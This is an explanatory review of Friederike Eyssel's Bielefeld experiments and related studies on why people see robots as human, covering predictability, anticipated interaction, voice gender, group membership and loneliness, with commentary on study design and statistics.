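# Friederike Eyssel's experiments on why people see robots as human

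## The three-factor theory and its first tests, 2007 to 2010

Friederike Eyssel is a social psychologist at Bielefeld University in Germany. In 2011 and 2012, Eyssel and colleagues published experiments on when people see a robot as human, meaning they credit it with intentions, feelings or a will of its own. They varied how predictable the robot seemed, whether participants expected to meet it, and what voice it had.

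They took many of their ideas from a theory that the psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo had published a few years earlier in *On seeing human* (2007). Epley and his colleagues defined anthropomorphism as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions to the real or imagined behavior of nonhuman agents. An agent here is anything that appears to act, such as a dog, a god or an alarm clock. Someone who says that a dog follows its owner from room to room is only describing behavior, but someone who adds that the dog can't bear to be alone is anthropomorphizing it, whether or not that is true.

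The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote of a universal tendency to think of all beings as like ourselves. Epley thinks this makes the habit sound far too uniform. An article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Epley teaches, gives the example of a driver who presses the pedal without a thought on most days, but pats the dashboard and begs the engine to start on a bad morning. The car is the same on both days, so a theory of anthropomorphism has to explain what changed in the driver or the situation.

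### Reasoning from people to things

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo treated anthropomorphism as inductive inference, in which people reason about an unfamiliar thing by starting from a familiar one. People are most familiar with humans, especially themselves. Someone watching a robot vacuum cleaner bump repeatedly into a chair leg therefore draws first on knowledge about humans and thinks the machine is stubborn or confused. The observer may then correct this idea by recalling that the machine has a bump sensor and a simple program, and applies whatever remains of the idea to the machine. Anthropomorphism should therefore be strong when knowledge about humans comes to mind easily and little happens to correct it.

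Some evidence for the correction step comes from research unrelated to robots. Adults distracted by another task become more willing to explain natural events by purpose, for instance that the sun shines in order to nurture life. In a 2010 review, *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, Waytz, Gray and colleagues attribute this to the effort that a fuller causal explanation takes. Young children and Alzheimer's patients also tend to favor explanations by purpose. On the 2007 account, such an explanation is the easy first answer, and distracted adults have no capacity left to revise it.

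The first of the three factors is elicited agent knowledge, which is knowledge about humans or oneself that a person applies to something nonhuman. The knowledge has to be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind, and applicable, meaning that it seems to fit the object. Resemblance to humans helps with both. Waytz, Gray and colleagues note that people attribute more mind to things that look human or that move at about human speed. A recent paper on robots, *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, adds voice, gesture and perceived membership of the observer's own group to these cues. Knowledge can also make people less likely to see an object as human. Someone who knows how the vacuum cleaner works has another way to explain what it does, and can easily correct a first impression that it is humanlike.

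Effectance motivation, a term that goes back to the psychologist Robert White in 1959, is the wish to understand, predict and deal effectively with one's surroundings. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* (Waytz, 2013) draws on two sources to explain why this wish should make people see a machine as human. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that one can predict a thing's behavior by assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of geometrical shapes moving about a screen, and all but one of the participants described a human drama. Heider later remarked that, taken simply as movements, the film was "a chaos of juxtaposed items", and that it made sense once the viewer read motives into the shapes. So a person who badly wants an explanation will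 turn to a human one, because it comes easily to mind and accounts for a great deal of behavior at once.

Sociality motivation, the wish for social contact and connection, also affects this inference. People who lack company look for it, so their knowledge of humans stays active in their minds, they notice faint social cues more easily, and they have little incentive to correct the impression that something friendly is there.

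### The variables the theory supplied

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo made their theory easier to test by setting out what researchers could vary. Their table crossed the theory's three factors, one cognitive and two motivational, with four kinds of influence: situational, dispositional, developmental and cultural. Situational and dispositional influences are the easiest to study in a laboratory, because a researcher can set up a situation and measure a disposition with a questionnaire.

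| Factor | Differences between situations | Differences between people |
|---|---|---|
| Elicited agent knowledge | Perceived similarity to humans | Need for cognition |
| Effectance motivation | Anticipated interaction; apparent predictability | Need for closure; desire for control |
| Sociality motivation | Social disconnection | Chronic loneliness |

The Bielefeld group took most of its variables from this list. Most entries should raise anthropomorphism as they increase, but apparent predictability and need for cognition should lower it. An object that does what everyone expects leaves nothing to explain. Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and people who enjoy it should do more to correct their first answer. Need for closure is the wish for a quick and definite answer. People high in it should settle on the first answer available, which is usually the human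 one. Desire for control is a stable trait that reflects how much a person wants to control events in their life. It belongs to effectance because people who strongly want control have more use for a way to predict what things around them will do.

The effectance row has two situational entries because the motive has two sources. One is uncertainty about the agent, which arises when it behaves erratically or the observer has no idea how it works. The other is an incentive to understand the agent, which anticipated interaction provides. Someone who will soon have to deal with a robot has a reason to work out what it will do, even if it has behaved with perfect regularity so far. Uncertainty can also occur without the incentive, as with a slot machine on another continent, which is unpredictable but of no concern to most people.

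Uncertainty and incentive might each add to anthropomorphism independently. Or they might work only in combination, so that unpredictability has an effect only on people who expect to be affected by it. A researcher can find out which is true only by varying both in one experiment.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo also separated the motives from the cognitive factor by how each behaves over time. Someone who has just been thinking about people can easily call human concepts to mind, but this effect fades unless something renews it. An unmet motive, like hunger, persists and can grow stronger until the person satisfies it. Suppose two groups of participants rate a robot as equally human, one because it has a face and the other because they can't work out what it is doing. If the researcher removes the face and asks again after a delay, the first group's ratings should fall, while the second group's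 should hold steady or rise until a clear explanation of the robot's behavior lowers them. Most experiments in this field collect only one round of ratings, so researchers can't use them to distinguish the two cases.

### Lonely people, two dogs and a runaway clock

The researchers who proposed the theory ran its first tests with collaborators. *Creating social connection through inferential reproduction* (2008), by Epley, Scott Akalis, Waytz and Cacioppo, reported three studies of loneliness. In one, participants who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire gave more human traits to gadgets such as Clocky, a wheeled alarm clock that rolls away so that its owner has to get out of bed to silence it. This correlation does not show that loneliness was the cause, because lonely people may differ from others in many ways, including how much time they spend with their gadgets. The other two studies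 addressed this problem by making people feel lonely in the laboratory, with film clips and other cues. Those participants became more inclined to describe animals as sympathetic and considerate, and to believe in ghosts, angels or God.

Epley and colleagues tested effectance in the same year. They had 132 participants fill in a questionnaire on desire for control, watch a video of two dogs, and then rate both dogs on humanlike characteristics. One dog moved fairly predictably and the other less so. Participants rated the less predictable dog as more human, and people with a high desire for control gave higher ratings than people with a low one.

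The study's most specific prediction was about how the two factors combine. If people with a strong desire for control anthropomorphize to gain a sense of control, the trait should matter most for the dog that is hard to predict. Statisticians call this pattern, in which the influence of one variable depends on the level of another, an interaction effect. The test for it gave p = .052, meaning that if there were no such pattern, chance alone would produce one at least this strong about 5.2 percent of the time. Psychologists conventionally want a figure below 5 percent. That threshold doesn't separate proof from refutation, but the result is still weak support for the prediction, and Waytz, summarizing the study in 2013, mentions only the two simpler findings. The video also showed two different dogs, so anything else that set them apart, such as how lively or anxious they looked, could have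 affected the ratings along with predictability.

Gadgets are easier to work with than dogs because a researcher can choose how to describe them. In one study, 32 participants judged 30 devices, including Clocky. The less predictable a device seemed, the more readily participants credited it with a mind. The sample was small, but each participant supplied many judgments. A result that holds across 30 devices is also less likely to come from the quirks of a single one than a result from two dogs.

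### *Making sense by making sentient*

The largest set of studies on effectance in these years appeared in *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010). In the first, participants said how often their own computer malfunctioned and how far they thought of it as having a mind. Those who reported more malfunctions tended to attribute more mind to the computer. But this correlation doesn't show which came first. A person who already thinks of a laptop as moody may notice and remember its failures better than someone who thinks of it as just a machine.

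Three further studies removed that doubt by controlling predictability directly. Participants evaluated gadgets and robots, some predictable and some unpredictable, and in all three studies attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. In one study, Waytz and colleagues also scanned participants' brains with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of neural activity. Brain regions involved in thinking about other people's mental states were more active for the unpredictable objects.

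Epley told Chicago Booth that perceiving a mind in such an object therefore "may not be mere metaphor". The scans provide some evidence that participants who tick "has intentions" on a questionnaire aren't just using a convenient figure of speech. But these regions are also involved in other kinds of thinking, so their activity can't establish that anyone believed the gadget had intentions. People may just think more, in every way, about an object that behaves strangely.

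The studies described so far concern uncertainty. To test the effect of incentives, Waytz and colleagues showed participants videos of a robot and offered a random half of them payment for predicting what it would do. All participants then rated the robot on anthropomorphic and nonanthropomorphic characteristics. The nonanthropomorphic ratings were included because payment might simply raise people's ratings in general. Participants who were offered payment anthropomorphized the robot more. The robot's behavior was the same for both groups, so the difference came from how much participants had to gain by understanding it. Of the early studies, this one is closest to the idea of anticipated interaction, because in both cases people have a practical reason to care what the robot does next.

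The last study tested the reverse, whether anthropomorphizing something gives people the sense of mastery they want. Participants watched short films of a set of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot. They described two of the four as if they were people and the other two objectively. After each description, they rated how well they understood the thing and could predict it. They felt more mastery over the things they had described as if they were people.

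This fits the claim that a motive subsides once a person satisfies it, but supports only half of that claim. Waytz and colleagues measured the feeling of understanding. They did not show that people who have reached this feeling then anthropomorphize less. In their 2010 review, Waytz, Gray and colleagues left open how well perceiving a mind satisfies the wish for prediction and control, or the wish for company. Waytz also questioned whether the mastery is real. Someone who treats a chess computer as a person may feel more in command of the game without winning more often.

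The finding also complicates the simpler studies, because unpredictability may lead people to humanize a thing, and humanizing it may then make it seem more predictable. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, a later paper that reviews this work, calls the relationship potentially bidirectional. A participant who has already humanized a robot may report that it seems predictable, so if experimenters ask about predictability at the end of a session, a successful manipulation can look like a failed one.

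### Robots on a screen

By 2010, effectance had support from several designs, including some with robots. In *Social Cognition Unbound*, a short overview from the same year, Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo wrote that the three factors appear to account for a significant amount of the variability in anthropomorphism. The studies support this reasonably well for effectance and loneliness taken separately. They provide less evidence on how the factors compare in size or work together, because none of them varied all three at once. The people who proposed the theory also produced nearly all the evidence.

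The gaps were larger for robots. Participants had watched robots in videos or evaluated them from a distance, much as they had the alarm clocks, and being paid for a correct prediction only approximates expecting to interact with one. A person about to meet a robot may feel nervous or curious, wonder how to behave toward it, and hope to get along with it. Some of these feelings have as much to do with sociality as with effectance. The 2007 table listed anticipated interaction under effectance alone, and nobody had yet tested whether it belonged there.

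No one had manipulated both predictability and incentive in the same experiment. Waytz and colleagues had manipulated them in separate studies, so it was unclear whether an unpredictable robot seemed more human to everyone or only to people who expected to interact with it. The loneliness studies had used gadgets, pets and gods. None of these studies had varied only a robot's voice, although a humanlike voice is an obvious way to bring knowledge about humans to mind.

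## The 2011 experiments on predictability and expecting to meet the robot

Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and Bobinger (2011), in *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior*, tested uncertainty and incentive in the same experiment. They varied whether the robot's behavior was easy or hard to predict and whether participants expected to interact with it, which gave four combinations. They then measured how human the robot seemed to participants and how much participants accepted it.

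Participants in the study did not interact with an actual robot. Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, describe the material as a picture of a robot with accompanying text. The abstract does not name the robot, but Flobi, a robot head with a cartoon-like face developed at Bielefeld University, is a likely candidate because the paper cites two works on its design. The abstract gives the direction of the result but not its size, and it omits the number of participants, the wording of the text, the group means and the statistical tests.

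Eyssel and colleagues report that expecting to interact with an unpredictable robot made people anthropomorphize it more and accept it more. They attribute the increase to this combination, one of the four tested, rather than to unpredictability or anticipation alone.

### Adding up or working together

Suppose participants rate a robot from 1 to 7, where 7 means very human. The averages in this table are invented and show two ways the experiment could have come out.

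| Group | Effect only in combination | Effects that add up |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable robot, no meeting ahead | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unpredictable robot, no meeting ahead | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Predictable robot, meeting ahead | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Unpredictable robot, meeting ahead | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If the two effects add up, unpredictability adds half a point whether or not people expect to meet the robot, and expecting to meet it adds half a point whether or not it is predictable. If the effect appears only when the two are combined, unpredictability adds a full point for people who expect to meet the robot and nothing for those who don't. This is an interaction effect, the kind of pattern the dog study had tested for.

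Comparing the average for unpredictable robots with the average for predictable ones doesn't distinguish the two patterns, because the gap is half a point in both. The averages are 3.5 and 3.0 if there is an effect only in combination, and 3.75 and 3.25 if the effects add up. To find the interaction, a researcher subtracts the effect of unpredictability when no meeting is expected from its effect when one is. The result is 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 for the combination and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the effects that add up.

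The 2011 abstract is most naturally read as saying that the effect appeared only, or mainly, when the robot was unpredictable and people expected to meet it. But its wording would also be true if the two effects simply added up, since expecting to meet the unpredictable robot would then raise its rating from 3.5 to 4.0. Deciding between these readings requires a test of whether the rise differed between the unpredictable and predictable robots, and the abstract doesn't include one. A statistically significant rise for the unpredictable robot and a nonsignificant one for the predictable robot wouldn't be enough, because a rise of 0.6 might pass the conventional threshold and a rise of 0.4 miss it, although the two hardly differ.

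Sample size matters more for this test than for the simple averages. Each of the four groups contains only a quarter of the participants, and each adds its own random error to the result. With groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference between the differences is twice the margin on a simple comparison of predictable and unpredictable robots. An experiment with 40 people might therefore estimate the overall influence of predictability fairly well but provide little information about whether that influence depends on expecting to meet the robot.

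### What the combination means for the theory

The 2007 theory treats uncertainty and incentive as two sources of effectance motivation, and later summaries also list them separately. *Exploring the balance between functionality and aesthetics* (2025), for example, lists uncertainty about a robot's behavior and the motivation to predict it accurately as two influences on anthropomorphism. This doesn't imply that their effects simply add up, since wanting to understand something arguably requires both a gap in one's understanding and a reason to close it.

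However, earlier experiments had found an effect of each factor without deliberately introducing the other. People thought unpredictable gadgets had more of a mind even though no meeting with them had been arranged, and people who were paid for correct predictions saw a robot as more human even though it behaved identically for everyone. If the effect occurred only when both factors were present, neither factor should have had an effect in those experiments.

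Perhaps the other variable was also present to some degree. People buy gadgets and may judge one partly by imagining life with it, which gives them some incentive. A robot in a video is also never fully predictable to someone who has not seen one before. *Exploring the balance between functionality and aesthetics* attributes this uncertainty to the novelty of robots and to causes of their behavior that people don't know or can't observe. On this account, both variables come in degrees and never quite reach zero in a real study. The 2011 result would then more likely resemble a milder version of the combination, in which each variable has a small effect by itself and a much larger one when the other is strong.

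Reviews of the field have tended to omit this condition. Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015), in *Anthropomorphism*, list predictability among the factors that affect how human a robot seems, without adding that the effect may depend on whether people expect to meet the robot. Broadbent (2017), in *Interactions With Robots*, cites the 2010 gadget studies as the experimental support for the idea that uncertainty increases anthropomorphism. The 2011 experiment gives some reason to doubt that an unpredictable robot will seem more human to everyone who sees it, though a designer who read only these reviews might conclude that it will.

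The same three researchers also published a four-page paper for a German conference that year, *Effects of anticipation of human-machine interaction and predictability of robot behavior* (Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and Bobinger, 2011). Its title includes the same two variables and two outcomes. It may well report the same data, so it should not count as a replication.

### A picture and some text

It is hard to describe a robot as unpredictable without implying that it does as it pleases. A participant who reads such a description and then agrees that the robot has a will of its own may only be restating the description, without any motive to understand the robot.

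The crossed design offers some protection against this. If the wording alone raised the ratings, it should have raised them by about the same amount whether or not people expected a meeting, because both groups read the same description. An increase only among people who expected a meeting needs some further explanation, though not necessarily effectance. People who think they are about to meet a robot may read about it more carefully and so take in more of what the text implies.

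A written description also gives participants no behavior to predict. Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues (2021), in *I See What You Did There*, distinguish between being able to foresee what a robot will do and regarding unpredictability as one of its qualities. They showed people videos in which the cause of a robot's reaction was visible, hidden or absent, so viewers had some behavior to make sense of. Someone who has only read that a robot is unpredictable has learned about the quality but has not yet failed to foresee anything. The theory concerns people who are struggling to anticipate what happens around them, and reading a text may produce only a weak version of that struggle.

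Participants may also not have meant their questionnaire answers literally. Zlotowski and colleagues compare such answers to statements about fiction. People say that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and leave out "in the stories". Someone who calls a robot's expression happy may likewise mean that a human with that face would be happy. Participants in all four groups could have answered this way, so it doesn't explain why one group gave higher ratings. But it does make a higher rating weaker evidence of what they believe.

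### Why accept an unpredictable robot?

The rise in acceptance is more surprising than the rise in anthropomorphism, because people generally want machines to be predictable, and the prospect of meeting an erratic robot might have put them off.

If the theory is right, anthropomorphism could produce the acceptance. A person facing an unpredictable robot thinks of it as something like a human, feels that it makes more sense, and becomes more comfortable with the idea of meeting it. In the 2010 film experiment, participants felt more mastery over things they had described in human terms, which fits the second of these steps. The theory also explains why acceptance should rise for the unpredictable robot in particular, since a predictable one already makes sense. But anthropomorphism and acceptance rose together, so we can't tell from that alone which produced the other. Participants might have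 warmed to the robot for some other reason and then given it more human traits as a compliment.

Wishful thinking is another possible explanation. People who can't avoid a meeting have a motive to believe it will go well, and believing this is easier when they know less about their partner. That motive would be closer to the wish for good company than to the wish for control.

Alternatively, the robot may just have sounded interesting. Mubin and Bartneck note that predictable agents can be boring and unpredictable ones interesting or frightening. A robot in a picture can't bump into anyone, so its unpredictability is more likely to interest people than frighten them. Much also depends on what participants were asked to accept. A later paper from the group, *Attitudes towards service robots in domestic environments* (Reich and Eyssel, 2013), gives an idea of the questions researchers ask.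 It measured willingness to have contact with service robots through statements such as "I would like to spend time with a service robot". A curious person could want to spend an afternoon with an erratic robot without wanting to own it.

### When the robot gets in the way

Mubin and Bartneck ran their own study, in part because the 2011 study had no real interaction. They built two small robots from LEGO Mindstorms kits, one with arms and a face and one without, and had participants steer them by voice through a game. The robot had to reach four checkpoints in order and shoot a ball after each. Participants believed they were testing how well the robot understood speech, but an experimenter hidden in another room was controlling it.

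In this experiment, predictability depended on how the robot behaved. Some participants had a robot that obeyed every command. Others had one that consistently got one command backwards, such as turning left whenever the player said right, which made it faulty but still predictable. The unpredictable robots made mistakes on a random 30 percent of commands. Some of them immediately corrected the mistake and apologized, and the rest did not.

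The researchers recruited 24 people and lost the data of one when the robot's batteries died. Participants noticed the difference in predictability. They also rated the unpredictable robots as more human, but the difference fell short of statistical significance (F(1, 19) = 3.58, p = .07). Mubin and Bartneck put the statistical power at 44 percent, meaning that if the true effect were as large as the one they observed, an experiment of this size would detect it less than half the time. Whether the robot did its job correctly had no detectable effect on how human it seemed, but with about six people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed one.

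Every participant in this game had a stake in what the robot did next, so the study corresponds to the half of the 2011 design in which participants expected to meet the robot. Unpredictability should make a robot seem more human under that condition, and the result gives some support to this prediction. The experiment had no participants without a stake, so it can't show whether unpredictability would have mattered less to them.

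The two studies had opposite results on measures resembling acceptance. After each round, Mubin and Bartneck asked participants to help calibrate the robot's hearing by judging whether pairs of tones were the same. The tones always differed, so the task went on until the participant mistakenly heard a match, and the researchers used the time as a measure of patience. Participants continued longer for a predictable robot (p = .05) and also left more time between commands when playing with one. Mubin and Bartneck count the 2011 experiment among studies that found a preference for predictable robots, but its abstract reports greater acceptance of the unpredictable one.

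The disagreement may come down to whether the robot's unpredictability causes the person any trouble. In the LEGO game, a wrong turn wasted the player's time, and the player wanted the robot to do as it was told. Reading about an unpredictable robot before a first meeting causes no such trouble, so the same person could well look forward to meeting the robot and then soon lose patience with it. Mubin and Bartneck themselves suggest that the robot's role matters, since owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo found its unpredictability engaging. An erratic robot is also hard to control, and only later experiments separated unpredictability from lack of control.

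### NAO and the desire for control

Within months of the first experiment, the Bielefeld group had itself tried to make the test more realistic. In *Manipulating anthropomorphic inferences about NAO*, Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2011) again varied predictability and anticipated interaction, this time with NAO, a commercial humanoid robot about 58 centimeters tall that many laboratories use. They list three advances over previous work: a setting closer to real life, a wider range of measures, and desire for control as an added personality variable.

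The abstract describes this design but reports no outcome for any of the three variables. It also gives no sample size, means or tests, and does not explain what made the setting more realistic. It therefore doesn't show whether the study confirmed the first experiment. The design is still worth following because each addition addresses a weakness in the earlier evidence.

A more realistic setting could strengthen or weaken the effects. Zlotowski and colleagues report that a physically present robot can seem more human than a virtual one. Its presence also makes it easier for participants to believe that they will meet it. But participants would also notice many things unrelated to the experiment, such as the robot's height, plastic shell and motor noise, and these may outweigh what they have heard about its predictability.

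The wider range of measures helps clarify what "human" means in a rating. Broadbent notes that researchers have used measures ranging from a single scale of humanlikeness to questions about emotion, intention, consciousness and free will. Another approach draws on research into how people deny humanity to one another, which the first 2011 paper also cites. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* summarizes this research as separating traits typical of human nature, such as warmth and emotionality, from traits that set humans apart from animals, such as refinement and rationality.

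Using several measures can help identify the motive. Seeing a robot as having intentions is most useful to someone who wants to predict it, because intentions explain what it will do, while seeing it as warm is more useful to someone who wants company. If expecting to meet an unpredictable robot raised ratings of intention but not warmth, that would favor effectance. A rise in warmth alone would suggest that participants were hoping for a friendly encounter. A single average across all human traits would hide the difference. However, using more measures also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance, so a reader would need to know how many measures changed and how many didn't.

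Desire for control had already come up in the dog study, where the crucial test narrowly missed statistical significance. Reich and Eyssel add that people with a strong desire for control tend to be assertive and decisive, and put more effort into explaining others' behavior.

In the NAO design, the clearest prediction involves all three variables. People should see an unpredictable robot as more human when they expect to meet it, and this effect should be greatest among those with a strong desire for control. The wording of the robot's description would be hard-pressed to explain that difference, since it ought to suggest the same answer to everyone. The result would not be conclusive, because researchers cannot assign people a personality trait. People who score high on desire for control may also do more explaining of every kind, and a researcher would want to check that they don't simply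 rate a robot higher on every trait, human or not.

Measurements of the trait are also imprecise. In their 2013 survey of 366 Germans, Reich and Eyssel used ten statements, such as "I love having control over my own destiny", which participants rated on a seven-point scale of agreement. The answers had a reliability of .71, where 1 would mean measurement without error. By the standard formula, that shrinks any correlation between the trait and something else by about 16 percent. The loss is modest, but it makes it harder to detect a three-way pattern, which already requires far more participants than a simple comparison.

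The survey was about attitudes toward household robots, so it can't supply the missing outcome for NAO. Reich and Eyssel cited the 2007 theory and older personality research to explain why desire for control should matter, but they cited no result from the NAO experiment.

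## Experiments on voice, group membership and loneliness, 2011 to 2013

The predictability experiments dealt with effectance, one of the theory's two motives. The Bielefeld group studied the cognitive factor, elicited agent knowledge, by varying a robot's voice. In *Activating elicited agent knowledge*, Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues (2012) wanted to make knowledge about humans come to mind more or less easily. They gave the robot a male or female voice that was either humanlike or robotlike, and compared the responses of men and women.

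The robot was Flobi, the cartoon-faced head from Bielefeld. *Robot's Gendering Trouble* (Perugia and Lisy, 2022), a review of 35 papers on gendered robots, describes the procedure. The 58 participants, 27 men and 31 women with an average age of about 23, watched a video in which Flobi spoke to the camera. Each participant heard only one of the four voices. Of the 28 studies in the review that varied the voice, 19 also varied something else, such as the name or the clothes. The Bielefeld group varied only the voice, so a difference in the ratings can't come from Flobi's face or name.

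### One experiment, two papers

Six months earlier, the group had presented results from the same experiment in a two-page conference paper, *'If you sound like me, you must be more human'* (Eyssel, Kuchenbrandt and colleagues, 2012). Perugia and Lisy treat the two papers as reports of one study with different measures, and the number, gender and average age of the participants match exactly. By their account, the short paper covers how much mind participants attributed to the robot, how far they accepted it, and how psychologically close they felt to it. The longer one covers how warmhearted the robot seemed, how far it seemed to share in a human essence, and whether participants wanted contact with it.

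According to the short paper, participants saw a robot of their own gender more positively and felt closer to it. They also anthropomorphized it more, but only when it had a humanlike voice.

Reviewers disagree about some of these results. Perugia and Lisy report in a table that participants found the same-gender robot more likable. But Widder (2022), in *Gender and Robots*, reports that the effect on likability in the longer paper was not statistically significant, and that the results for closeness and contact were mixed. Perugia and Lisy's list of significant effects of matching gender includes closeness and anthropomorphism from this experiment but not likability, which is consistent with Widder's account of the likability result. Widder also criticizes the longer paper for not discussing effect sizes, but thinks, based on the group averages, that the differences are big enough to matter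 in practice.

The result most relevant to the theory, the one about the humanlike voice, is an interaction effect, and 58 people is a small sample for detecting one. The experiment combined two robot genders, two kinds of voice and two participant genders, so each of the eight averages rests on about seven people. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, the true difference between same-gender and opposite-gender pairs would have to be about 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual ratings vary) with the humanlike voice and zero with the robotlike one. Effects that large are rare in social psychology, and when an experiment this small detects a weaker one, it tends to overestimate its size.

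### What a voice brings to mind

Listeners can usually tell within a few words whether a speaker is a man or a woman, largely from pitch. According to earlier research cited by Perugia and Lisy, people hear a fundamental frequency of about 110 hertz as male and about 210 hertz as female. Once listeners have identified a voice as male or female, they can draw on what they know about men or women, which is nearly all knowledge about people.

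A recognizable gender should therefore help such knowledge come to mind. A humanlike sound should make that knowledge seem to fit the robot better, because listeners who hear a mechanical voice stay aware that a machine is talking.

Within the theory, only self-knowledge could explain why men and women should respond differently. A woman who hears a woman's voice has an especially familiar model to draw on. In the short paper, Eyssel and colleagues suggest that a "projection mechanism" could underlie the results, which would mean that people assume the robot has thoughts and feelings like their own.

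There are therefore at least three things that Flobi's voice might have called up, and each predicts a different pattern of ratings.

| What comes to mind | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Humans in general | Everyone rates the robot with the humanlike voice as more human |
| A gender stereotype | Everyone rates the female robot higher on "female" traits and the male robot higher on "male" ones |
| Oneself | Men rate the male robot as more human, and women the female robot |

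The experiment distinguishes between these patterns, and its results fit the last one best. If stereotypes had determined the ratings, both men and women should have found the female-voiced Flobi more warmhearted. Eyssel and Frank Hegel did find stereotyped ratings when they showed 60 people pictures of Flobi with long or short hair and differently shaped lips. Participants gave the female-looking version more communal traits, such as warmth, and the male-looking version more agentic ones, such as assertiveness. But for the voice experiment, Perugia and Lisy list no overall difference between the male and female robots on any measure.

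Widder concludes from the wider literature that men like robots more than women do, but that would not explain the pattern either. The same-gender pairs (men with a male robot and women with a female one) and the opposite-gender pairs both include men and women, so a general enthusiasm among men would raise both averages by about the same amount.

As in the 2011 experiment, participants may have given human traits to the robot because they already liked it. But of the effects it reports, the short paper limits only the one on anthropomorphism to the humanlike voice. If liking had driven the ratings of humanness, those ratings should have risen with the robotlike voice too. This is a reasonable argument for taking the anthropomorphism result seriously in its own right, although the sample was too small to compare the two voices securely.

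The effect appeared only with the humanlike voice, which also fits the theory, since a matching gender might bring self-knowledge to mind, but that knowledge might seem to fit only if the robot sounds human. Alternatively, the robotlike voices may have sounded less clearly male or female, so that participants noticed the match less. Participants rated the voice on a seven-point scale from female to male, and the ratings of the male and female voices differed significantly. Perugia and Lisy warn that a significant difference isn't always enough. In one study they reviewed, the "male" robot averaged 5.50 and the "female" robot 6.07 on a scale from masculine to feminine. The difference was significant, but participants had placed both robots toward the feminine end.

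The design can't separate similarity to oneself from membership of one's own group. To a woman, the female Flobi's voice is somewhat like her own, and it is also the voice of another woman. People often see their own group as more fully human than other groups, and they can do so without comparing anyone to themselves. A researcher could test for projection by having participants rate their own personalities first. If they project, a shy woman should find the female Flobi shy and an outgoing woman should find it outgoing. If they favor their own group, both women should describe it in similarly flattering terms.

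### Does a matching gender usually help?

Other researchers' work gives little reason to expect that people generally prefer a robot of their own gender. In 2009, Mikey Siegel, Cynthia Breazeal and Michael Norton had a robot ask 134 people for donations. Participants tended to find a robot of the opposite gender more credible, trustworthy and engaging, and men were more likely to give money to the female robot, though Widder judges the effects small. In the papers they reviewed, Perugia and Lisy found 16 measures on which the robot's gender and the participant's gender had a significant joint effect. Eight favored a match and eight a mismatch, and they call the evidence on adults inconclusive.

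Most of those measures concern trust, mood or behavior, so they don't directly contradict the Flobi result. A person might donate more to one robot and see more of a mind in another. But the Flobi experiment is the only evidence in that list that matching gender affects anthropomorphism.

The Bielefeld researchers later varied robot gender in a live setting with colleagues in Augsburg. In *Keep an Eye on the Task!*, Kuchenbrandt, Häring and colleagues (2014) introduced the robot NAO as either Nero, with a low voice, or Nera, with a high voice. For about ten minutes, the robot instructed each of 73 participants in sorting either tools into a toolbox or sewing equipment into a sewing box. An earlier group of 30 people had rated the two tasks as equally complex and demanding. Participants who sorted sewing equipment anthropomorphized the robot less and were less willing to accept its help in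 future than those who sorted tools, regardless of the robot's gender or their own.

A gender stereotype can therefore affect how human a robot seems, but in this experiment the stereotype came from the task, not the voice. Widder takes the result to mean that people see robots as male by default, and so as out of place working with a sewing box. That would explain why the female voice didn't change the effect, but only if a name and a voice are too weak to overcome the default. Participants in the Flobi experiment, however, evidently noticed the voice.

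Kuchenbrandt and colleagues also describe the earlier Flobi experiment in this paper. They write that participants attributed more mental capacities to a robot of their own gender, but they don't mention that this was true only when the robot sounded human.

### Armin and Arman

If gender worked by marking Flobi as a member of the participant's own group, other signs of membership should work too. Eyssel and Kuchenbrandt (2012) tested nationality in *Social categorization of social robots*. According to *Robot prejudice* (Jarrett, 2012), 78 German students volunteered to help improve a prototype and saw identical pictures of a robot. Half of them read that it was called Armin, a typical German name, and came from a German developer. The others read that it was called Arman, a typical Turkish name, and came from a Turkish university.

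The students thought Armin had more of a mind and was warmer. They felt closer to it, were more willing to live with it, and considered it better designed, although everyone had seen the same design.

The theory didn't directly predict this. The 2007 table lists perceived similarity to humans, but Armin and Arman were equally similar to humans. The theory can explain the result afterward if a compatriot resembles oneself and so brings self-knowledge to mind, but research on how people deny humanity to outsiders predicts it without that extra step. The higher rating for design is a problem for both accounts, because it suggests that students favored Armin in every respect and attributed more of a mind to it as part of that general preference. They may also have assumed that German engineers build more capable robots, which has little to do with seeing a robot as a member of their own group.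 Jarrett adds that the researchers didn't measure participants' prejudice against Turkish people, so nobody knows whether unprejudiced students would have shown the same preference.

A related experiment with NAO and 45 participants avoids some of these difficulties. The Bielefeld researchers used a minimal group, one based on a trivial distinction, which has no history, reputation for engineering or stereotypes attached. Participants still evaluated NAO more positively and anthropomorphized it more when it belonged to their group, and they became more willing to interact with robots in general. *When a robot's group membership matters* (Kuchenbrandt, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013), a journal article on the same question, may draw on the same data, so it shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

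The minimal-group result means projection is less needed to explain the voice experiment. If a trivial group label can make NAO seem more human, a shared gender could do the same for Flobi without people drawing on their knowledge of themselves. The result doesn't rule out projection, since people may also assume that members of their own group think as they do.

### A lonely audience for Flobi

Sociality motivation, the wish for social contact, was the last of the three factors that the Bielefeld group tested on a robot. Earlier experiments had made people feel lonely and then asked them about pets and gods. In *Loneliness makes the heart grow fonder (of robots)*, Eyssel and Reich (2013) activated feelings of loneliness in some participants, who then anthropomorphized the robot Flobi more than a control group did.

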